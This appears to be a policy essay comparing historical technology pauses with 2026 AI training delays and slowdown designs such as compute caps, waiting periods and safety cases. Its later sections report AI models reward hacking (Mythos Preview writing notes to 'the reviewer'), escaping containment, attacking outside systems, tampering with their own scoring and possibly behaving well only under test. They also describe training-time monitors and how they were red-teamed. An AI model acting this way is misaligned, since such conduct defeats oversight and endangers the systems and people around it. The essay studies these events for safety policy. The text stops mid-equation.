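Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes within five months killed 346 people (AIAA's *737 Max Cleared to Fly by FAA* (2020)). In both, a system called MCAS, meant to prevent stalls, repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The US ban on the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in the country's history (Levin's *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (2020)). Boeing had to rewrite the software so that it no longer relied on a single sensor, and pilots needed new training. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could still make test flights during the ban to check the changes. When the FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, it said it would inspect each newly built MAX itself before approving it to fly (FAA's *737 MAX Timeline*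 (2020)).

The repair seems to have worked, since MCAS caused no further crashes in the four and a half years after the ban ended. But in January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing (CBS News).

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's failure to train and supervise its factory workers properly (*Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025)). It also criticised the FAA for not making Boeing fix repeated problems in how it recorded the removal of parts. FAA inspectors were still approving each new MAX when the plane left the factory, and they didn't catch the missing bolts. The NTSB said Boeing and the FAA had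 improved since the accident but still needed to get better at spotting manufacturing risks (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025)).

### What made some pauses more productive

Four explanations seem plausible for why some pauses worked better than others: people knew what was wrong, they had a clear condition for resuming, somebody had the money and authority to enforce it, and researchers could still work with the technology. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the shortest pause produced rules that shaped genetic engineering for decades and the longest produced a procedure that officials hardly used.

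| Pause | Length | Was there a known fault? | Condition for resuming | Who decided? | Could people run realistic tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months | No | Agreed containment rules | Scientists, then the NIH | Yes, in lower-risk experiments |
| Gain-of-function | 38 months | No | A new review framework | US government, for its own funding | Not for the paused experiments |
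| Shuttle after Challenger | 32 months | Yes | A redesigned and tested joint, among other changes | NASA | Yes, full-scale rocket firings |
| Shuttle after Columbia | 30 months | Yes, but poorly understood | 15 recommendations, 3 of them unmet | NASA | Only in part |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 20 months | Yes | New software and pilot training | FAA | Yes, test flights |

Knowing the fault helps people use a pause well, but it isn't essential. Biologists in 1974 only suspected a danger and still used their time well. NASA knew which piece of foam had destroyed Columbia but not why foam came off in general, so removing that piece solved only part of the problem. People can also focus too narrowly on a known fault. Engineers fixed the Challenger joint and MCAS, but the organisations that had let those faults through kept making similar mistakes.

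All five pauses had a condition for resuming, but such a condition only helps if it can be met and meeting it makes the technology safer. Engineers could fire a rocket motor and see whether the new joint leaked. The government could meet its condition for gain-of-function research by publishing a document, whether or not anyone became safer. After Columbia, eliminating all debris proved impossible, and NASA flew without meeting that requirement. Crippen and colleagues warned that when an organisation turns requirements into goals because they prove difficult, its staff learn that nothing is required. A requirement to prove that a model is safe could easily become a goal in the same way if nobody knows how to prove it.

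Money and authority mattered less than one might expect. NASA had plenty of both after Columbia, but it was judging its own work under pressure to launch. The arrangement for the 737 MAX was better, because Boeing paid for the repairs and the FAA decided whether they were good enough. An outside authority isn't always needed, since NASA also decided for itself when to resume after Challenger, and that repair worked. Outside authority matters most when the work isn't finished and somebody has to say no. The FAA's record with the door panel shows that a regulator with the power to refuse can still miss problems.

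Realistic testing is the most convincing of the four. NASA grounded the shuttle for about the same time after each accident, but it fixed the booster joint much more successfully than the tank's foam. It could fire a complete booster on the ground, whereas only a launch fully reproduced what happened to the tank. NASA could still have tested the foam much more than it did, so it was partly to blame for its difficulties.

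These cases therefore give some support to Nora Belrose's argument that safety researchers need access to the technology. But the engineers needed access only for testing, so the technology didn't have to stay in ordinary use. The shuttle flew 25 times before the risk fell much, because NASA kept flying without dealing with the main dangers.

Unmanned rockets are a better example of learning through use. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a rocket typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each weakness they discovered. Developers can learn a lot this way if they can tolerate the failures.

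The Columbia case also suggests that people use a pause better when they know roughly how long it will last. NASA might have chosen a different solution if it had planned for two years from the start, instead of hoping to fly within months. A single two-year pause could therefore be more useful than several six-month extensions. For AI, however, a fixed end date would also encourage companies to have new data centres ready for the restart.

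### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Three of the five pauses followed fatal accidents. Investigators had wreckage, recordings and a chain of causes to follow, and the public was willing to wait. Many people want to slow AI to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened yet, so researchers would have much less evidence to study.

According to Benjamin and colleagues, the space shuttle's risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. So even if NASA had stopped flights in 1985 and eliminated every danger in such an assessment, it would have removed only about a fifth of the risk. That may be too pessimistic, because engineers already knew that hot gas was eroding the O-rings and were working on a permanent fix. A pause would have helped a lot if managers had taken that evidence seriously. AI agents have attacked computer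 systems without being asked, which may be a similar warning if developers treat it as one.

The pause in recombinant DNA research is the closest match to an AI slowdown in its timing, because scientists stopped before anything went wrong. But they could contain a dangerous organism in a laboratory with methods they largely understood. A highly capable AI might look for ways out of its containment, which bacteria can't do. It might also behave well only while people were testing it, whereas observation doesn't affect whether a rocket joint leaks.

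The shuttle and the 737 MAX also changed little during their pauses, so what engineers had learned still applied. After a pause, an AI developer would probably build a more capable system, and its problems might be new. The Freon episode shows that even a small change to a familiar machine can undo earlier safety gains.

Another difference is whether rivals could continue the paused work. NASA had no competitor that could take over its missions, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX everywhere. The gain-of-function pause covered only research that the US government funded, so it is a better guide to what might happen if one country paused AI alone.

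These well-known cases aren't a fair sample either. Accidents lead to official inquiries, which look for mistakes, so the best-documented pauses may make organisations look worse than they usually are. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board mentions in passing that NASA also stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked parts. NASA fixed those problems before anyone died, and few people remember those pauses. During other pauses, people probably did nothing useful and were lucky afterwards, and those would leave even less of a record.

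## What AI developers have done with delays so far

AI developers have also delayed their own work, mostly in 2026 and usually for a few weeks. Nora Belrose called an earlier period, the years before GPT-3, the last "pause" for alignment research. She predicted that a real pause would bring another winter for alignment research, in which researchers would come to accept plausible but false ideas that they couldn't test.

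### Alignment research before GPT-3

Nobody was slowing AI down in the years when researchers developed the transformer and GPT-2. Alignment researchers lacked money and people as well as models. The world spent roughly $10 million a year on AI safety around 2017, so progress may have been slow simply because the field was small.

The researchers also achieved more than Belrose's account suggests. In 2016 Dario Amodei and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described reward hacking, where an AI finds a way to earn its reward without doing the task. One example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so switches off its vision. Ten years later, OpenAI and Anthropic both suspected that reward hacking had contributed to their worst incidents.

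In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could train an AI by repeatedly choosing the better of two short clips of its behaviour. With about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Another OpenAI group applied the method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2022 OpenAI had used it on GPT-3, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

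Researchers needed only small experiments to invent the method, though they needed larger models to show how useful it was. The abstract theory of the period hasn't had a comparable success, and Belrose's point about theory is the part of the complaint that holds up best. That point counts against a pause that stops experiments more than against one that only stops larger models.

### Holding back finished models

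A developer can delay releasing a finished model or delay training the next one. Only a training delay directly slows progress in capabilities. A release delay gives other people time to prepare, but the developer can continue its research and use the unreleased model to help.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It promised to discuss the policy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement.

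In the meantime, OpenAI worked with four outside research groups. Cornell researchers found that readers rated text from the full model only slightly more credible than text from the next largest. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but warned that it wasn't reliable enough to use alone. The company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

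OpenAI made reasonable use of the nine months, and outsiders could check some of its work because they had the model. But two graduate students published their own copy of the full-size GPT-2 in August, so the last few months of the delay protected less than OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's research didn't visibly slow down, and the company published GPT-3 the following May.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. The team that later became METR tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources, but it never had access to the final version.

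During this delay, in February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine that ran on an early GPT-4, and it insulted and threatened some users. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, with a weaker model, three months earlier. These launches set off the commercial race criticized in the open letter, during the same seven months that OpenAI spent making GPT-4 safer.

### The six months after the open letter

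The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause, and no AI lab agreed to one. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but that was already its plan. By September, Google had released PaLM 2 and begun training Gemini, Anthropic had released Claude 2, and Meta had released Llama 2. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July.

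Some of the safety work proposed in the letter went ahead anyway. In July seven companies promised the White House they would test their models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts. In September, three days before the six months were up, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the protections the company would need before building more dangerous models. The letter may have helped bring about these promises. A pause might have produced stricter ones, but it's hard to say because none took place.

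### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

The team published its best-known paper that December. The researchers trained GPT-4 on the answers of a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, and found that on language tasks GPT-4 often still performed about as well as GPT-3.5. The experiment was a simple stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are.

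Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up their team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune*, citing several people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it anything close to 20%.

OpenAI had never defined the promise precisely enough for an outsider to check. It didn't say how much compute it had secured, what would count as alignment work, or how it would spread the compute over the four years. Because the promise was for 20% of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, rather than 20% of its current compute, it shrank relative to the total each year. If OpenAI's compute has tripled each year since then, the promised amount is now only about half a percent of the total.

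### Promises to stop training

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that policy with a more flexible one. Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

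Other companies made similar promises. Meta said in 2025 that it would stop developing any model whose critical risks it couldn't reduce. OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it had strong safeguards. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand that they keep their promises, in a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

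OpenAI was due to act on its promise that same month, and it partly did. Anthropic had dropped its own promise but later still delayed training several times. A written promise therefore hasn't been a very good guide to which company would slow down, though it may have made it harder for OpenAI to do nothing.

### Claude Mythos and Anthropic's repairs

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Axios reports that the model had found and exploited flaws in widely used software that nobody had noticed for nearly two decades. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave selected companies and open-source projects access, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. How much safer this made software depends on how many flaws they fixed in time, which is still unclear.

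Not every delay in release has been voluntary. By June Anthropic had released Claude Fable to ordinary customers, with safeguards against cyberattacks. A week earlier, President Donald Trump had signed an order asking companies to show the government new models 30 days before general release. After Fable's release, the government restricted it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

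*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic also spent the spring repairing its security. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and stopped work on most new product features. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights and blocked its computing clusters from sending data out by default. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

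This kind of condition worked well for the space shuttle's booster joint. But the effort largely missed the tests that outside organisations ran on Anthropic's models. In July the company found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems because a contractor's test environment was accidentally connected to the internet.

Anthropic's work on training had more to do with alignment. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on thousands of automatically scored tasks. In February, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model.

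By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid in case they learn to hide what they are doing. In April it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after fixing them. Anthropic describes this as a freeze on changes, so it may have delayed training much less than a month-long halt to training would have.

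To see what these checks might have prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where it knew or suspected a model could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave as badly in the same simulated cyberattack scenarios.

This is the best evidence so far that a developer made a model safer by stopping to fix something, but it doesn't measure what the April freeze achieved. The experimental model trained only on suspect tasks, whereas about a tenth of the tasks in actual training had problems. Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings, so some bad tasks stayed in use.

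In *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, Woodward and Rogoyski call the company's account more candid than most. But they object to its talk of "motivated reasoning" and a "willing" model, which they think distracts from the company's admission that it built training tasks faster than it could check them.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI stopped some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, an attack it disclosed on 21 July. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

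OpenAI had another reason for the delay besides the attack. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model, as described in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Its policy required it to hold back development until it had better safeguards. Some training of Astra continued where it met the new security rules, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure systems.

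OpenAI used the time mostly for containment and monitoring. It isolated programs that run code written by its models, and added controls to keep riskier work off the internet. Before the attack, it hadn't monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. Detectors check the model's internal activity at each word or word fragment it produces, and send anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

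OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 38 days after it disclosed the attack. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

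These are large improvements, but OpenAI was comparing two different models. It credits Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed pretraining, so most of the gain may have come from work that began before the pause. The company also ran the tests itself, and a model can behave well in a test without doing so everywhere.

The containment work soon failed when, in September, a research model found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and briefly got limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to 20 September, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates it to 2 September. TechSpot also reports that the company's kill switch failed.

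OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It would restart only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October. If the escape happened on 20 September, this pause lasted at most eleven days.

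This time OpenAI barred all internet access during frontier training and began a systematic search for other ways a model could escape. A short pause was long enough for these steps, but probably not for finding out why models try to escape. OpenAI's condition for restarting was its own confidence, which nobody else could measure.

### Anthropic's delays from August to November

Anthropic also slowed down that summer. After the July incidents, it stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and built a system to detect and block escape attempts during training. Most of that training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still on hold until a person reviewed them or a better detector was ready. Anthropic had also stopped hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers until the testers accepted new rules, such as checking before each test that the model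 couldn't reach the internet.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the two companies' pauses a good first step but said companies needed to use the time for serious preventive controls, "which still seem to be missing" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI had a second escape within weeks.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wants to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from pretraining,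 reinforcement learning and inference to alignment and related work.

This six-week delay to pretraining is the longest that any frontier developer has announced for safety reasons. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since smaller-scale research continues.

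Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve, with no fixed end date. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. This waiting period addresses a weakness of the Mythos delay, during which Anthropic could use the model while the public waited.

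None of these decisions has produced a result yet. The delayed training run hasn't started, and nobody knows whether its security will be good enough by January or what Anthropic will do if it isn't. It will take months to learn whether the people Anthropic moved can make the next model better aligned. Two weeks may be long enough to find obvious misbehaviour in a new model, but probably not to understand and fix it.

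### What outsiders could check

The table compares the delays in release and training. It leaves out Anthropic's three discarded days and its 14-day rule, which the company has only just adopted.

| Delay | What the developer held back | Length | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Release of the full model | Almost 9 months | The model, for selected researchers |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | General release | 7 months | Early versions of the model |
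| Mythos Preview, 2026 | General release | At least 2 months | The model, for selected partners |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Changes to training tasks | About a month | Nothing until the company described it in August |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | Monitoring as it stood before the repairs |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | A METR review was planned |
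| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning | 11 days at most, if the later date is right | The company's incident report |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Possibly the work itself, through evaluators inside the company |

Outsiders can test a model if a developer gives it to them, but it's much harder to confirm that a training run isn't happening. In August, Anthropic told reporters that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had stopped some of its training for several weeks. The two periods probably overlapped, and nobody outside seems to have noticed.

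The November delay raises the same difficulty. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next six weeks on reinforcement learning anyway. In that case, the delay would barely affect its work. Another reader replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. That is plausible for an outright lie, but not for a real delay that happens to suit the company's schedule. To tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans, an outsider would need to see the training plan from before the decision and a record of how the company used its chips during the delay.

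Amodei writes that evaluators with access similar to an employee's have begun work inside Anthropic. They might be able to do this, but their value will depend on what they can publish.

OpenAI has already allowed a close inspection of its internal monitoring, but the inspection didn't evaluate the changes that the pause was for. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system. They could read OpenAI's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave the company a 61-page report. They studied the system as it was on 21 July, when the changes were still in progress.

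According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, METR also reviewed the Hugging Face attack itself, and OpenAI had published the result by the end of August, when Anthropic's review was still only planned. Outside testers can also get less access over time. The UK AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its tests, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 weeks later without letting the institute test it first.

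### How many people and chips work on safety

A delay is worth more if more people can use it to work on safety. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on related subjects such as policy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. These totals depend on who counts as a safety researcher, and the 2025 figures are probably too low for late 2026.

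Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 technical staff is significant in a field that small. If all of them worked full time on alignment, they would add about a sixth to McAleese's 2025 total. People who have spent years on pretraining know how models work, but many will need time to learn the new subject, and six weeks isn't long. If they stay in their new roles beyond January, the move could easily matter more than the delay.

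Figures for compute are worse. The best recent one is from Chen, who told *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety. That is a change, so we can't tell the total share from it. The shift is also well short of 20%, but OpenAI's compute has grown so much that it is probably far larger than the Superalignment team could have expected. If it applied to all $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026, it would be worth $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year.

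OpenAI spends some of its safety compute on monitoring its own models. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the inference it covers, which is a much smaller share of its total compute. Monitoring can stop an attack in progress, and OpenAI clearly needed more of it. But it is a recurring cost that will rise as the company runs more agents, whether or not researchers learn to train models that don't attack anything.

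## How the design of a slowdown changes the jump and the use of time

When AI companies delayed their own work, they also decided how to use the chips and staff this freed. A law or an agreement between companies could settle that in advance. Slowdown proposals differ in how much net delay they produce, how much catching up they leave for developers to do afterwards, and whether they shift any effort to safety.

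### Full stops and rising ceilings

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared a week after the employees' letter of July 2026, describes a simple way to enforce a full stop. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave any remaining chips idle. They couldn't train better models, though they could generate training data beforehand, and they would keep finding more efficient ways to run the models they had.

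This version gives safety researchers no chips. The group would like to reserve some for them, but inspectors would then have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. This kind of stop would also keep money coming in for more chips. The group sees it as a stopgap until regulators have better rules ready. It fears that if a long international agreement collapsed, the unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff, so it proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" in its scenario for such an agreement.

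*AI breakout time* suggests basing the limit on how long a skilled team would need to get from the permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. This measures the overhang in months, which is more useful than measuring it in FLOP. But that time shrinks as chips and methods improve, so regulators would have to keep tightening the limit to preserve the same amount of warning time.

A gradually rising ceiling on the size of training runs leaves developers with less to catch up on than a complete stop does. Suppose the ceiling doubles every year, while the largest runs would otherwise have grown fivefold a year, and methods improve sixfold a year either way. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year instead of 30-fold, which is 73% of normal progress on a logarithmic scale. After two years, developers are about six and a half months behind. If the ceiling were then removed overnight, they could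 enlarge their training runs about sixfold, which would make up those six and a half months. After a two-year stop in which chips and methods kept improving, they could make up two full years.

A rising ceiling is roughly what Leicht (2026) means by "flattening the curve" in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He thinks halting AI and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder, but choosing its speed might work. He also complains that nobody has clearly explained how pacing would operate. A rising ceiling is one of the clearer answers, but it doesn't move any effort into safety. Developers would probably use the freed compute to serve customers and improve training methods.

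### Caps on research compute and minimum shares

A cap on compute for capabilities research restricts experiments as well as large training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, 19% on customers and 4% on other research, which includes safety. Under a cap of about 20%, the share for customers rises to 51% and the share for other research rises to 11%. Most of the freed compute therefore goes to customers, though safety research gains some.

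Developers would keep using new chips and methods under such a cap, so they wouldn't build up a store of unused improvements. But when the cap ended, they could move many chips from serving customers back to capabilities research. A company that raised that research's share of its compute from 15% to 64% would have more than four times as much compute for it almost at once.

The AI Futures Project's July proposal sets minimums instead. A company would have to use at least 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. A company could get around this limit if a customer used its model to generate training data and sold the data back, so the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on their customers' data. This design directs far more effort to safety than a plain cap does. It also allows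 a bigger rebound, because a return from 5% to 64% would multiply research compute nearly 13-fold.

The chips for safety research could also come from those used to serve customers, rather than from capabilities research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk is lower to begin with. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Every new ability would still arrive on its original date, so there would be nothing to catch up on. Like Gan's earlier numbers, these depend on the productivity of safety research, which has not been measured. But if they are even roughly right, the allocation of compute affects the risk more than the length of the delay does.

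### Telling safety work from capabilities work

Any rule that favours safety research has to distinguish it from capabilities research, but Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, calls alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable". Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This prevents capabilities work from passing as safety research, but it would also put a good deal of useful alignment work under the cap.

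The AI Futures Project instead proposes requiring companies to publish everything they do with their safety compute. It expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and it thinks companies know far more about their own work than regulators do. Under this rule, inspectors would only need to check that a company had published. A company that secretly used its safety compute to look for better training methods would pay for the whole search and then have to share the results with every competitor.

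Realistic safety experiments often use a company's secret code, so researchers might study outdated models instead if publication would expose it. The group would therefore exempt some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask outside auditors for more exemptions. It would start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all on capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the system seemed to work. Even then, the group assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% of compute on them directly.

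Publication won't discourage every company. DeepSeek already publishes many of its methods by choice, so some companies evidently think the benefits of sharing outweigh the drawbacks. Published improvements in training methods would also help rivals in other countries that the rule doesn't cover. Publication is still a better test than asking officials to judge each experiment's purpose, because they can check whether a company has published.

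Someone also has to check what companies use their chips for. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) argues that nearly every slowdown design needs this check, except switching the chips off, because companies could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored chips. In Larsen and Dean's full proposal, companies would log every job, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. They would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had not classed as capabilities research, and an outside auditor would check the whole report.

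Larsen and Dean think extra precautions could keep the error at about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company capped at 15% could be using 21%, and one capped at 5% could be using 11%, more than double its allowance. Very tight limits therefore need much better auditing.

### Waiting periods

Amodei suggests making companies wait an initial 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could extend the wait. The initial period is much shorter than the nine months in the AI Futures Project's example.

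If a company had to wait before using new models for its own research, it would still use new chips and methods, so little hardware or algorithmic overhang would build up. When a nine-month rule ended, though, researchers would immediately get AI assistants nine months better than their old ones. The public could also get new models before the company used them for research, which would give everyone else more time to respond. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

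None of this guarantees more safety research. The group would ideally exempt safety work from the wait, since researchers need access to the newest models to study them, but inspectors would then again have to distinguish safety work from capabilities work. Amodei's wording leaves another gap, because a company might make many small improvements, each too minor to count as significantly more capable.

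### Permission tied to a safety case

A slowdown could instead require developers to show that their next step is safe enough. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, calls for testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work, other developers would pause related work, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Pausing rivals too would keep the first developer from falling behind, though one version relies entirely on voluntary participation and public pressure.

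In the AI Futures Project's July version, outside assessors with an employee's access to each company would estimate the danger in advance, and the company would have to keep it below a limit. The group thought such a system might cut the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent 1% risk a month, the group's example limit, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group points out that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight-hours.

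When developers need assessors' permission to proceed, the net delay depends on how hard safety turns out to be. Chips and methods accumulate while a developer waits, but assessors could count a sudden jump as a danger and refuse to approve it. Requiring permission also gives companies a reason to choose safer methods even when those are ten times less efficient, which no simple cap does. Research that takes several years to produce results may be neglected, because assessors would focus on danger in the coming months.

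The main weakness of risk limits is that they depend on assessors' judgement. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the process against a company it disliked. A compute cap applies to everyone equally. In July the group called risk limits its best guess at the ideal system, but by December it preferred caps on research compute for now. Amodei still prefers to block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. The group's approach seems sensible because nobody can estimate these risks well today. It would start by limiting compute, which auditors can count, and add safety cases as they become reliable.

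### Forecasts of the delay

The AI Futures Project estimates these effects with a model of a leading developer. Its inputs are compute for training and experiments, and the labour of human researchers and AIs. As AIs improve, they do more of the research, which brings the next AIs sooner. Members of the group choose different values for the strength of this feedback.

| Measure | What it delays | Forecast delay |
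|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 | The fastest phase of AI progress | About a year |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
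| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The first row is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate. The others are Lifland's medians of wide distributions. The 60- to 90-day estimates generously assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The 14-day estimates assume the rule lasts throughout the takeoff.

The 14-day wait delays progress more than Anthropic's six-week training delay because the wait applies to each new model, while the training delay happens once. On this forecast, only about one day in seventeen of the training delay remains after catch-up, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates how much remains. A developer could therefore announce the longer delay and slow progress less.

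Larsen and Dean think even the year gained from a 15% cap is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

### How much depends on AI-driven research

A simpler model shows how sensitive the forecasts are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) covers the same stretch of progress as Gan's 18-month scenario, with ability F rising from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. F grows at the rate

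dF/dt = θ × e^(ρF) × √(xK),

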